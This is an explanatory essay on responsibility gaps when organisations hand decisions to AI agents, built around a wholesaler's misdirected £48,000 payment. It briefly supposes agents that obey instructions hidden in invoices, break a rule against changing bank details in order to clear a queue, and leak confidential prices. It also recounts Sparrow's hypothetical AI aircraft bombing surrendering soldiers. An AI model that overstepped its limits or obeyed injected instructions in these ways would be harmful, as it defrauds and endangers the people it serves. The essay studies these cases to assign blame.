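# Responsibility gaps and moral disengagement when organisations delegate decisions to autonomous systems

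## What is a responsibility gap, and where does the idea come from?

A responsibility gap occurs when an automated system causes harm that someone seemingly should answer for, but nobody meets the usual conditions for being responsible. The term dates from 2004, when Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* applied it to machines that learn. His examples included lifts, Mars rovers and robot pets. Philosophers and lawyers have since applied the idea to weapons, self-driving cars and medical software. It is now relevant to office work too, because organisations hand tasks such as paying invoices and screening job applicants to AI agents.

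An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions itself, without a person deciding each step. Many current agents consist of a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) with access to tools such as an email inbox, a database or a company's bank account. According to Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025) in *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, such systems differ from ordinary tools in that they reach their goals without explicit instructions for doing so, and people delegate decisions to them.

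### The parties behind an agent

The developer is the organisation that builds the model or the agent. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work, sets its task and gives it access to systems. Someone on the deployer's staff configures the agent, which means writing its instructions and deciding what it may do alone. There may also be an overseer, a person whose job is to watch the agent and approve, correct or stop what it does.

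Suppose a wholesaler uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The payments manager configured the agent, which reads invoices, matches them to orders and prepares 4,000 payments a day. Two clerks share the job of approving the payments, which gives each of them just over 14 seconds per payment in an eight-hour day. A fraudster posing as a regular supplier emails new bank details. The agent enters the new account in the supplier's record, a clerk approves the next payment along with hundreds of others, and £48,000 goes to the fraudster.

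The fraudster is guilty of fraud but has vanished. It is still unclear who is responsible for the wholesaler's part in the affair, and each party there knew only some of the facts. The developer understood the model best but had never seen the supplier. The manager knew the suppliers but not how the model weighs an email, and the clerk saw the payment but not the email behind it. *Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* describes the same problem in hospitals, where the developer never saw the patient, the clinician may not understand how the model reached its advice, and the hospital may lack the expertise to evaluate what it bought.

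### Four senses of "responsible"

Part of the difficulty is that "responsibility" has several senses. Porter and colleagues start from a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in which the most general sense is causation. They suggest that something is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the result. By that test, the forged email, the manager's settings, the agent's update and the clerk's approval were all causes. But causing harm does not by itself make someone blameworthy. The handbook chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives the example of a laboratory scientist who stumbles because a fly gets in her eye, breaks a tube of toxin and so kills her colleagues. She caused the deaths, but we would not normally condemn her for them.

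Blame requires more, because to blame people is to hold that they deserve reproach, resentment or punishment for what they did. Suppose the payments manager had read a warning from the bank about forged requests to change account details, and had still let the agent change those details on its own because it saved time. The manager would then be to blame.

Answerability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to those it affects, whether or not one is to blame. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener defends this duty in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) with Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Kiener thinks the driver still owes the parents an answer, if only a short one, because he caused a kind of harm that he had an obligation to guard against. By that test, the clerk who approved the payment is answerable, however careful the clerk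 was. Kiener admits that most philosophers do not recognise answerability without fault as genuine moral responsibility.

Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty, and it can exist without moral blame. The real supplier is still waiting for £48,000. Its contract is with the wholesaler, so it will normally claim against the wholesaler, even if no employee did anything wrong. It cannot claim against the agent, because no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons.

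The last sense of responsibility is a duty, attached to a role, to prevent future harm. The developer stands out here because it can make the agent treat any change of bank details as suspect for every customer at once. The clerks also have a duty to prevent harm, but Porter and colleagues add that a person should be able to fulfil such a duty with the capabilities and support they have, and it is hard to see how anyone could check a payment properly in 14 seconds. Four people could each name a different party as responsible for the £48,000 and all be right, because each could be using a different sense of the word.

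### The control and knowledge conditions

Blame usually requires two conditions, which Porter and colleagues trace back to Aristotle. The control condition is that the person could have influenced the outcome, meaning they had a practical choice about whether to bring it about and were not, for example, acting under duress. The knowledge condition is that they could reasonably have foreseen the outcome.

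Ignorance excuses people only if they had no duty to know better. A driver who causes a crash by running a red light cannot plead that she had never heard of the rule, because drivers have a duty to know it. So the clerk who saw a familiar supplier's name and a plausible amount has a decent excuse, while the manager's excuse depends on what a competent payments manager ought to know about fraud. Most of the hard cases with agents depend on what someone ought to have known.

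### Matthias's argument

Matthias begins with ordinary machines, for which the two conditions give clear results. An operating manual lists what a machine will do in normal use, and so passes control from the manufacturer to the operator. Even a candle has an unwritten manual of this kind, so you are responsible if you burn your house down with one, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes. Sometimes nobody is at fault, as when a technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle into a hole because of a sandstorm and a twenty-minute signal delay. In such cases, society drops the matter and shares the cost.

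Learning machines break this arrangement, on Matthias's account, because their makers no longer know what belongs in the manual. In a conventional program the programmer writes every line, and every error is the programmer's error. From there control shrinks by stages:

1. Expert systems draw conclusions from stored rules and search for their own route through them. The programmer no longer dictates the order of the steps but can still read and correct every rule.
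2. Neural networks hold what they have learned in a large matrix of numerical weights, which nobody can read directly. Their makers can only run tests and infer the contents from the results.
3. Reinforcement learning systems go on learning by trial and error while they work. Errors are how they improve, so the maker has to permit them.
4. In genetic programming the maker sets up a simulated evolution, and the evolution writes the program.
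5. Autonomous agents act out of their makers' sight. A maker may hear of a fault only long after it happened, when it is too late to intervene.

As makers give up control over a machine, the people and situations it meets increasingly shape its behaviour. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so he misses a meeting and a good deal of money is lost. The lift had been changing its own parameters to suit the building's traffic, and its manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented the wait. Knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance would not have helped, since a statistic cannot rule out a particular error. Matthias allows that a manufacturer who fails to advertise the dangers properly may be responsible for having sold such lifts. This is a different charge from being responsible for the wait, and a more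 promising one than his bleak conclusion suggests.

Matthias thinks that in a growing number of cases a human supervisor cannot restore control, either in principle or for economic reasons. The machine may have information that the operator lacks, or may handle too many variables too fast for anyone to follow. A system that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas exists because those areas have no senior pathologist, and if every machine came with an expert to check it, nobody would need the machine. The wholesaler is in much the same position, because it bought an agent to avoid employing enough clerks to examine 4,000 payments.

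Matthias argues that we cannot realistically give up learning machines, because simpler programs cannot handle tasks such as traffic control and automated diagnosis. The result is a growing class of machine actions that nobody controls enough to be justly blamed for.

Matthias says explicitly that the gap lies on the human side. His argument also needs to show that the machine cannot take the blame instead, and others have supplied this part. If the wholesaler switched its agent off, for example, nobody would feel that justice had been done. In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) list the minimum requirements for a responsible agent, including moral awareness, understanding and judgment, and find that no present machine meets them. Porter and colleagues argue that an AI system cannot take the blame because it cannot choose to act differently.

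The third stage of Matthias's 2004 argument about lifts only loosely fits an agent built on a language model. Such an agent does not usually change its weights while it works, so its developer can at least test a fixed model before release. The other pressures still apply. Nobody can read the weights like a rule book, and the agent acts out of the developer's sight. Vallor and Vierkant add that chance in a model's outputs and its complex interactions with its environment also make it unpredictable. An oddly worded email can trigger an action that no test covered. Matthias's critics dispute that this excuses the people who deployed the agent, since they could have chosen not to use it.

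### Four gaps instead of one

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, and the argument is mainly about blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that there are at least four connected gaps, that some of their causes are organisational or legal, and that systems that do not learn can also create them.

The culpability gap is the one Matthias originally described. AI makes outcomes harder to predict and control, which gives people legitimate excuses. At the wholesaler, the developer can say that it had never seen such an email, the manager that the agent had passed its trials, and the clerk that the screen looked normal. If all three excuses are valid, nobody is to blame. Bureaucracies and companies produced such cases long before machine learning. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, because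 it is difficult to find a responsible individual when many people each contributed a little. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can count on a good excuse have less reason to prevent the next accident.

A moral accountability gap arises when people can no longer explain to one another why they acted as they did. For example, a doctor may be unable to give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis because it came from an opaque system. Similarly, a supplier who asks a wholesaler why a payment it was owed went to a stranger may learn only that an AI agent proposed the payment and a clerk approved it. Technical opacity is one cause, and commercial secrecy is another, since a developer may understand its product quite well but decline to explain it.

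Public accountability is the duty of public officials to explain their conduct to a forum that can question them, pass judgment and impose consequences. A private wholesaler has no such duty, so the accountability gap applies to it only by analogy, perhaps with its auditors as the forum. If the same agent paid housing benefit for a council, the gap would apply directly. Discretion that used to belong to case officers would move to programmers and data analysts, often at private firms. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's research on welfare systems in some US states, where contractors could not or would not explain their systems' mistakes.

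The active responsibility gap arises before any harm occurs, when people who build or use AI do not see their duty to prevent harm, or see it but lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. The payments manager may believe that spotting fraud is the developer's job. The clerk knows that checking payments is part of a clerk's job, but has a queue of 2,000 and a supervisor who wants it empty by five.

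Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, objects that the list puts problems with different causes and solutions under one name. An agent that explained its reasons would let the clerk give the supplier a proper answer, but there might still be nobody to blame for the loss. The objection is fair as a criticism of the word "gap". It also gives a practical reason for distinguishing the four problems, since a wholesaler that buys a more explainable agent could easily assume it had dealt with all of them.

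### Nobody responsible, or nobody found

By Da Silva's own definition, a responsibility gap exists when the leading theories of responsibility let us assign less responsibility than we strongly intuit someone should bear. A storm that wrecks a house therefore leaves no gap if everyone took reasonable precautions, because even if the owner wants someone to blame, nobody thinks that someone must be responsible.

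If someone is responsible for a harm but cannot be identified, there is no responsibility gap. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of stepping in chewing gum on the pavement. You will probably never learn who dropped it, but whoever did is responsible. The chapter treats the Herald of Free Enterprise in a similar way. The ferry capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium on 6 March 1987, and nearly 200 people died. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had left out lights that should have been in the captain's cabin. On the chapter's reading, several people were responsible, and the difficulty is working out how much responsibility each should bear.

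Da Silva reports, however, that the philosopher Philip Pettit uses the same ferry case to illustrate a gap. The official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts could not identify any individual who was seriously enough at fault. The disagreement is largely about definition. The case is not a gap if the term means that nobody at all is responsible, but it may well be one if the term means that individuals can fairly bear less blame than the deaths seem to demand.

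Definitions in the literature often don't distinguish cases where someone is responsible but hard to identify from cases where no one is responsible. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, describe gaps as situations where responsibility is "difficult or impossible" to attribute, which covers both. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept defective and proposes replacing it with two. Epistemic responsibility gaps would cover trouble in identifying who is to blame, and control misalignments would cover misplaced control.

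At the wholesaler, the difference depends on what an investigation could find. Suppose nobody remembers letting the agent change bank details on its own, but investigators then find a log showing that the payments manager turned on that permission in March, a week after the bank's warning. Someone was responsible all along, and the wholesaler lacked only a good record. Now suppose instead that the developer had tested the agent against forged notices, the manager had told it to refuse them, the clerk had checked the payment with reasonable care, and the agent misread one email in a way no test had revealed. Investigators with a complete log of everyone involved in the payment would still find nobody to blame.

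## Do autonomous systems really leave nobody responsible?

If everyone at the wholesaler took reasonable care and the agent still paid £48,000 to a fraudster, some philosophers would conclude that nobody is responsible for the loss. Others would hold somebody responsible, usually whoever decided to use the agent, and a few think a loss with nobody to blame is not much of a problem. The best-known argument for a responsibility gap, after Matthias's, comes from the ethics of war.

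### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft under the control of an AI system that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The system has not malfunctioned or mistaken them for someone else. It has a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow argues that nobody can fairly face one here:

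1. Fighting a just war requires that we can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible, because an autonomous weapon can make choices that they neither predicted nor controlled.
3. The commanding officer is not responsible, because the officer's orders influence the weapon's choice of target but do not determine it.
4. The weapon is not responsible, because we can only hold something responsible if we could punish it, and a machine that cannot suffer cannot be a target of punishment.
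5. Using such weapons in war is therefore unethical.

Sparrow compares the programmers to parents whose children have grown up and left home. He thinks docking a machine's wages or destroying it would count as punishment only if we could feel that we had wronged the machine if it turned out to be innocent. His closest comparison is with child soldiers. Their commanders do not fully control them because they make real decisions, but the children are too young to be fully responsible for what they do. Sparrow expects machines to be in this position for the foreseeable future.

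The premise about just war does not carry over to the wholesaler, since commerce has no principle that someone must be responsible for every lost payment. Even in war, Sparrow accepts that accidents sometimes leave nobody responsible, and he objects only to weapons that typically do so. The other premises carry over more easily. The developer is in the programmers' position, and may have warned its customers that forged emails sometimes fool the agent. The payments manager is in the officer's position.

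The comparison between manager and officer is weaker than it looks, because Sparrow's argument depends on a weapon that deliberately chooses the wrong target. He accepts that an officer who orders long-range artillery fire is responsible when a shell lands off target, and he thought the autonomous weapons in service in 2007 were still like artillery in this respect. The wholesaler's agent misread an email, which makes it more like a stray shell than like Sparrow's aircraft. An agent that understood the rule against changing bank details, and broke it to clear its queue, would be much more like the aircraft.

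### Wanting someone to punish

In 2016 the legal scholar John Danaher added a psychological premise to Sparrow's argument. He argued that people are retributivists, meaning that when something causes harm they want to hold somebody responsible and punish them. If nobody deserves punishment, this desire has no proper target. Danaher called this a retribution gap. Da Silva distinguishes it from a responsibility gap, which does not depend on anyone's wish to punish.

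Danaher worried that people would satisfy the desire to punish in bad ways. The unpaid supplier might demand that someone lose their job, and the wholesaler might sack the clerk whose name is on the approval. A manager who had ignored the bank's warning could instead announce that "the AI" was at fault and that the company had replaced it. Danaher thought that if people were often unable to satisfy the desire to punish, they might eventually trust the law less.

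In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) tested part of this with a version of Sparrow's story. They recruited 398 people online in the United States, Japan and Germany, and kept 307 after excluding those who failed an attention check, answered too fast or were not native speakers. Everyone read that a General Smith had sent an aircraft to attack a metal factory, and that the pilot had bombed surrendering soldiers instead. For some participants the pilot was Woods, an experienced human, and for others EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Participants rated on seven-point scales how wrong the bombing was, and how causally and morally responsible the pilot and the general were.

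Participants judged the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held the robot less morally responsible than the human pilot, but its average rating was still above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and no different from the midpoint in Japan. Sparrow had written that we "typically baulk" at the idea of a morally responsible machine, but these participants mostly did not. They also held the general more responsible for sending the robot than for sending the human. The table gives the size of both differences as Cohen's d, the distance between two averages in standard deviations.

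| Country | Participants | How much more responsible the human pilot was than the robot | How much more responsible the general was for sending the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Japan | 87 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Germany | 117 | 1.22 | 0.73 |

Average responsibility across the pilot and the general was about the same in both versions, so participants did not react as though a robot pilot left part of the responsibility unassigned. They gave some of it to the robot and more of it to the general, although they still held the general who sent the robot less responsible than a human pilot.

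The result supports Danaher's premise only in part, because Kneer and Christen asked about responsibility, not punishment. The story also described a deliberate atrocity by a system that takes "its own decisions", which could lead readers to treat the system as a person. People might react more mildly to a misdirected payment. Kneer and Christen add that they tested only one scenario and that all three countries are rich, educated and democratic. Above all, a widespread wish to blame somebody does not show that anybody deserves blame.

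### Is there anything missing?

Daniel Tigard thinks that the demand for a culprit is sometimes a mistake. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the argument of Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, as a dilemma. If we can trace responsibility for the harm to a human being, there is no gap. If we cannot, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame either, then nobody is, so the demand for a culprit has no basis and there is still no gap.

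At the wholesaler, a manager who ignored the bank's warning would be to blame. Tigard would say that if everyone took care, the supplier has no more reason to demand that someone be blamed than a person whose house was wrecked by a storm. The supplier can still demand its money and an explanation, and Tigard argues that explanations can meet some of the needs that seem to call for blame.

The step from "nobody is a fitting target" to "the demand has no basis" is doubtful. Da Silva reports a definition by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich that helps to test it. On this definition, a gap exists only if a machine with some minimal agency does something, nobody is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. If the forged email would have fooled any careful bookkeeper, a human would not have been to blame either, so there is no gap and Tigard is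 right. But if the email was crude and the agent changed the bank details despite instructions to refuse such requests, a bookkeeper who did the same would probably face a disciplinary hearing. The supplier suffers the same loss either way, and the blame has disappeared only because the wholesaler replaced the bookkeeper with an agent, so it seems reasonable to feel that something is missing.

Peter Königs accepts that cases of this kind may occur, and asks why anyone should mind. Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, quotes him at length in order to disagree. Königs's argument runs roughly as follows:

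1. The most serious worry about gaps is practical, because people who expect to escape blame have less reason to prevent harm.
2. Anyone whose negligence, recklessness or malice leads a system to cause harm is still to blame, however autonomous the system is.
3. A gap can therefore arise only where nobody was careless or malicious.
4. In those cases there is no carelessness for blame to deter, so the gap does little damage.

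Champagne replies that a responsibility gap is a problem by definition, just as a calamity has to bother someone to be a calamity. This doesn't settle much, because Königs could agree that every gap is a problem to some degree and still think that the degree is small. Champagne also has in mind robots whose decisions no longer depend on their makers at all, and he says that nobody has built one.

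He makes a better point about evidence. When a product fails, we usually infer that the manufacturer was negligent. With a system that learns, one bad result is poor evidence of negligence, because even a careful maker would see some. A manager who ran every trial and a manager who ran none may each end up with a single misread email. Königs is right that the careless manager is to blame, but if nobody can tell the two apart, the careless one has little reason to change. Poor records would then cause the damage that Königs thinks he has ruled out.

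### Responsibility for taking the risk

Many critics of the gap trace responsibility back to the decision to use the system. On this view, known as the tracing reply, people are responsible for the risks they knowingly take. The payments manager knew that the agent sometimes makes errors that nobody can predict, and used it anyway. The critics therefore hold the manager responsible when such an error occurs, even if the manager did not foresee the particular email. This is a good answer to Matthias, because people who cannot predict a particular error can usually predict that errors of some general kind will happen.

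Danaher discusses a stronger version by the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, who claims that delegating a decision does not reduce a person's responsibility for the outcome. If hospital managers let a machine divide the budget among treatments, Di Nucci thinks they are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves.

Sparrow anticipated the tracing reply in his discussion of artillery and rejected it for two reasons. Armies buy "smart" weapons because they expect them to hit the right target more reliably than ordinary ones, so it is odd to treat their autonomy as mere inaccuracy. And if a weapon really does choose its own targets, he thinks it is unfair to hold the officer entirely responsible for a choice the officer did not control. Both reasons are compatible with the more modest claim that the officer is responsible for sending the weapon. A system can be more reliable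 overall than the alternatives and still make unpredictable errors.

The tracing reply does fail when the risk was worth taking. Champagne reports an example by Huzeyfe Demirtas, in which a soldier shoots an arrow into a war zone and kills someone. Demirtas says she is not responsible for the death if she took all reasonable precautions. Similarly, suppose trials showed that the wholesaler's agent would misdirect one payment in a million, or about one a year at 4,000 payments a working day, while the staff who used to do the job misdirected three a year. Suppose also that the manager still had someone telephone the supplier before any payment over £50,000. The manager could predict that a payment would probably go astray within a year or so, and would still be right to use the agent. When £48,000 disappears, the manager has to explain the decision to deploy the agent, but tracing produces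 blame only if there is no good explanation, and here there is one.

Champagne rejects the example of the arrow because an autonomous machine can go its own way without malfunctioning. He instead compares it to the revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are little cowboys, and asks whether we would issue such guns to the police. We wouldn't, but that seems to support the tracing reply, because most people would blame whoever had issued the gun if a cowboy bullet swerved into a bystander.

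Tracing also fails, or leads to someone else, when the deployer did not know about the risk. If the developer had found that its agent obeys instructions hidden in invoices and said nothing, the blame would move from the manager to the developer. A manager who accepted the risk of misdirected payments also did not accept the risk that the agent would send one supplier's confidential prices to another. If no competent person in the manager's position would have foreseen that leak, the decision to deploy doesn't make the manager blameworthy for it.

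### Too many people to hold responsible

Kiener argues that when we look for a responsible person, we find too many. On his view, anyone who contributed to a harm they had an obligation to guard against is answerable for it, which can include many people on an AI project. In one of his examples, Carol designs software that makes a self-driving car speed up when its sensors report a clear road, but the software sometimes mistakes a short gap in fog for one. Dan, the car's owner, has bought fuel-saving tyres that grip poorly on wet roads. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash, and Kiener thinks Carol and Dan are both answerable for it.

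Kiener thinks that everyone who contributes to a harm must answer for all of it. If it takes two assassins' bullets to kill a man, each assassin answers for the whole death. A larger contribution may create a stronger duty to answer, but even a small contributor has that duty. People whose work played no part are exempt, however bad it was. For example, if the wholesaler had a second fraud filter that would also have missed the forged email, but the payment never reached it, the engineer who built that filter does not have to answer for the £48,000.

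This still leaves the developer's engineers and testers, the manager and the clerk. Kiener thinks that having so many answerable people creates a dilemma, because holding everyone answerable is impractical and singling out a few is arbitrary and unjust. The second claim seems too strong. The supplier wants to know what went wrong and what will change, and the manager who set the agent's permissions can say much more about that than a tester who has never heard of the wholesaler. Kiener also allows that we may approach those with more responsibility first.

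Kiener also considers the objection that blame is still missing. He replies that once people reliably answer to those they have harmed, it is unclear what else we would need blame for, unless their answers reveal a fault. This is a plausible view about how much blame should matter, but it does not show that anyone is to blame when the agent ignores a clear instruction and everyone around it has taken care. Someone can therefore accept that responsibility is as abundant as Kiener claims and still believe that sometimes nobody is to blame for a harm.

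### Taking responsibility without being to blame

In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) accepts that nobody may be to blame for what an autonomous system does, and asks what people still owe the victims. If a child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap, we expect the child's parents to apologise, make sure the cousin is unhurt and help clean up, even though they didn't do it. If they only told the child off, as a stranger at the next table might, we would think they had misunderstood what it is to be a parent.

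Goetze explains this by moral entanglement. When it is unclear where a person's agency ends and the behaviour of another person or thing begins, that person has reason to take on the duties of a blameworthy person, such as apologising, explaining and repairing the damage. Strong entanglement creates an obligation, while weak entanglement creates only a reason that other reasons can outweigh. People who develop AI systems are entangled with them because they choose the training data, set the goals and judge when training has finished, so their intentions shape whatever the system does. The manager who wrote the agent's instructions seems to be in a similar position. The manager would then ring the supplier, apologise, get the payment sent again and find out how the email got through, even though nobody could fairly reprimand the manager.

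One difficulty is that Goetze measures the strength of an entanglement by how central the connection is to a person's identity. Being a parent is usually central, but configuring a payments agent usually isn't, so a contractor who set up the agent and left a month later would have only a weak reason to do anything. The account is therefore least demanding where staff care least about their agents, which is where organisations most need someone to take responsibility. A duty based on a person's role and powers would avoid this problem.

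Another objection is that people cannot create responsibility just by declaring it. Kiener answers that they don't need to, because they were already answerable. On his account, the declaration lets others hold them answerable without choosing someone arbitrarily, which would also resolve his dilemma. *Taking responsibility for the outcomes of autonomous technologies* (*Ethics and Information Technology*, 2025) continues the work on this proposal.

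Champagne and Tonkens suggested that a person could accept blame for a robot's acts in advance. A manager who agrees beforehand to answer for the agent can still ask for more trials, narrower permissions or another clerk, and can refuse to take the blame if the wholesaler says no. Once the money has gone, the manager can only apologise and help repair the damage.

### Gaps that might be welcome

Six years after describing the retribution gap, Danaher argued that some responsibility gaps are a good thing. He starts from tragic choices, in which two moral obligations conflict, neither outweighs the other, and the person who chooses is left with a moral stain either way. One of his examples is a doctor who can save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50. People deal with such choices by persuading themselves that the choice was not tragic, by passing it to somebody else, or by making it and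 bearing the guilt. If they pass it to another person, that person suffers instead. A machine does not suffer, so delegating to it spares everyone the guilt, but only if we resist the urge to trace responsibility back to the people who delegated.

Danaher limits the claim to tragic choices, and to systems that we have good reason to trust and that take the competing moral considerations into account. Stopping a fraudulent payment is not a tragic choice, because the wholesaler has no obligation to pay a thief. The choice would be closer to tragic if the wholesaler could not pay everyone one month and its agent decided which suppliers must wait, with a known risk that a late payment could bankrupt one of them.

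This example also shows how an organisation could create a gap on purpose. The wholesaler could tell its agent to protect cash flow, watch it delay payments to the suppliers least likely to sue, and describe the result as the agent's decision. Rubel and colleagues call this agency laundering. Danaher discusses their example of Facebook, which promised changes after advertisers used its automated categories to target antisemitic adverts, but denied responsibility for what had happened and cited the complexity of its system.

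Danaher replies that if the choice really was tragic, there is nothing to launder, because nobody ought to bear responsibility for it. To keep organisations from abusing this excuse, he wants them to establish openly, before they delegate, that the choice is tragic and that the benefits justify the loss of human agency. He suggests that social insurance funds could compensate people who suffer unexpected harm. The safeguard is sensible, but it works only if someone has to answer for calling the choice tragic. The wholesaler has an obvious interest in calling it that, since it would rather say the agent had to choose than admit to paying the suppliers it feared. Danaher's defence of gaps therefore requires someone to be responsible for the decision to delegate.

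### What remains of the gap

For an organisation's agents, the gap that survives these objections is a narrow gap in blame. It arises when an agent does something for which we would blame a competent person, but the deployer had good reason to use the agent, everyone involved took reasonable care, and nobody concealed a known weakness. The supplier can still claim its money and an explanation, but it has nobody to resent. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, argue that much of the debate about AI repeats an older philosophical dispute about how far responsibility depends on reactions such as resentment. That seems right for this gap, since whether it matters depends on whether resentment without a proper target is a real loss or a feeling that people should learn to let go.

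Much depends on what counts as reasonable care, which the deployer largely controls by deciding how many trials to run, which permissions to grant and how many people to employ. The wholesaler's case in the original example would not count as a responsibility gap, because the company gave its clerks far too little time to check payments. If anyone chose that arrangement, they are to blame for it. But it may have grown out of several years of budget cuts, none of which looked unreasonable to the person who approved it.

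## Can an organisation itself be responsible for what its agents do?

Suppose five managers each approved one of the budget cuts that left the wholesaler's clerks with 14 seconds per payment, but none of them chose that figure. This is another case of the problem of many hands, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson described among government officials.

Thompson (1980) thinks the usual responses distort the idea of responsibility. One is to blame whoever is at the top, so the wholesaler's chief executive would answer for the clerks' workload without ever having heard of it. Another is to blame the organisation collectively. Thompson instead asks what each person caused and willed, and examines the excuses that go with each question. The manager who approved the third cut might say that the clerks would have been overstretched without it, which is an excuse about causation. She might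 add that nobody told her how long a proper check takes, which is an excuse about her will, since she did not knowingly choose a bad result. Thompson then asks whether each excuse removes responsibility or only reduces it.

The method works well when somebody has a bad excuse. A manager who approved the cut knowing that a proper check takes two minutes cannot escape blame by pointing to the other four. But if all five excuses are good, the method leaves nobody to blame for the workload, even though the wholesaler seems to have done something wrong.

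The problem can also arise before any harm occurs, when a group needs to do something and it is nobody's job. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* calls this the forward-looking form. *AI and the Diffusion of Responsibility* (2026), published in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, gives examples of what organisations say when asked who is responsible for their AI: they have a committee, the IT department approved it, or they trust their staff. Each answer is reasonable, but an organisation that gives all of them may have nobody who is clearly responsible for the risk.

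### Blaming the company itself

Philosophers use the word "agent" for anything that has aims and beliefs and acts on them, and some think that this includes companies. Christian List and Philip Pettit developed the best-known version of this view. They count an organisation as a moral agent if it faces choices that matter morally, can judge the reasons for and against each option, and has enough control to act on its judgment. A company with a board, written policies and a way of revising them can meet these conditions, whereas a crowd at a bus stop does not.

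In *Group Responsibility* (2019), List argues that such a group can bear responsibility that does not reduce to the responsibility of its members. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* points out that "collective responsibility" can mean either that each person in a group bears some responsibility or that the group itself does. List makes the second, stronger claim. He thinks it supports civil and even criminal liability for companies, and that it may close responsibility gaps where a group causes harm that its members' individual responsibility does not fully cover.

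Applied to the wholesaler, the argument would be that the company controlled the outcome and had the means to foresee it, even if no single manager did. Its budget procedure covered how much each cut would save but not whether the clerks could still check payments. The company had records of the clerks' workload and could have changed the procedure at any time.

*Corporate Weakness of Will* describes a long-running debate in business ethics about whether it is ever right to blame a corporation itself. A sceptic would say that "the company should have asked" just means "someone at the company should have asked". To answer the sceptic, List and Pettit need to show that a company's decisions can differ from those of its members.

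### Three managers and one decision

Suppose the wholesaler asks three managers whether to deploy a second agent to order stock. Company policy allows this only if the developer holds a security certificate and the agent has spending limits. The managers vote on each condition.

| | Does the developer hold a certificate? | Does the agent have spending limits? | So, should the company deploy it? |
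|---|---|---|---|
| Finance manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| IT manager | Yes | No | No |
| Operations manager | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three managers think the developer has a certificate, and two think the agent has limits. Only the finance manager thinks both are true, so the other two oppose deployment. Nobody has reasoned badly. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

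The company has to decide which majority to follow. If it follows the majority on the conclusion, it rejects an agent that meets both conditions according to the company's own minutes, and it cannot give the developer a consistent reason. If it follows the majorities on the two conditions, it deploys an agent that most of its managers oppose.

Suppose it does the second. The IT manager turns out to be right about both the certificate and the limits, and one night the agent spends £90,000 on stock that nobody needs. It is hard to say who decided to deploy it:

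- The finance manager wanted to, but the other two managers did not, and one vote out of three cannot carry a decision.
- The IT manager opposed deployment and was right about everything. However, the agent would not have gone live without the IT manager's vote on the certificate.
- The operations manager wrongly said that the agent had limits, but also opposed deployment, because of a mistake about the certificate.

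List and Pettit argue that this is why a company is more than the sum of its members. The wholesaler's procedure produced its view that it should deploy the agent, and most of the people who took part reject that view. Only the wholesaler held the whole view and had the power to act on it.

The sceptic can still reply that the managers knew how the company would combine their votes, and that the IT manager, who knew about the missing limits, could have raised the alarm outside the meeting. The dilemma shows that a company can decide something most of its decision-makers reject, but not that the company then deserves blame that no person deserves. That also depends on whether the managers could reasonably have done more.

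### When does a procedure leave nobody responsible?

Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, who proved a theorem about votes of this kind, define two defects in decision procedures. A procedure leaves a gap if it can produce an outcome for which no individual is responsible. It fragments responsibility if it can make different people responsible for different features of the same outcome. The wholesaler's vote seems to fragment responsibility, because the IT manager helped establish that there was a certificate, the operations manager helped establish that there were limits, and neither supported both.

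Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, report the theorem that, in settings like the discursive dilemma, a procedure without gaps or fragmentation must be a dictatorship, where one person determines the group's decision. Braham and van Hees count people as responsible if they did not take the action most effective in preventing the outcome. If an organisation lets several people settle different parts of such a decision, it therefore cannot guarantee that one or more identifiable people will each answer for all of it.

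Fragmented responsibility may still be acceptable if one person answers for the certificate and another for the limits, and each had time to check. An organisation can also share most of the work and still leave one person with the last word. According to Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Naumov and Tao found that when a decision takes several steps and everyone can see what has happened so far, a procedure avoids gaps only if there is always some step at which one person can settle the matter either way. They call this an elected dictatorship. The person can vary with the course of events. For example, the three managers could advise, and their vote could determine which director then decides.

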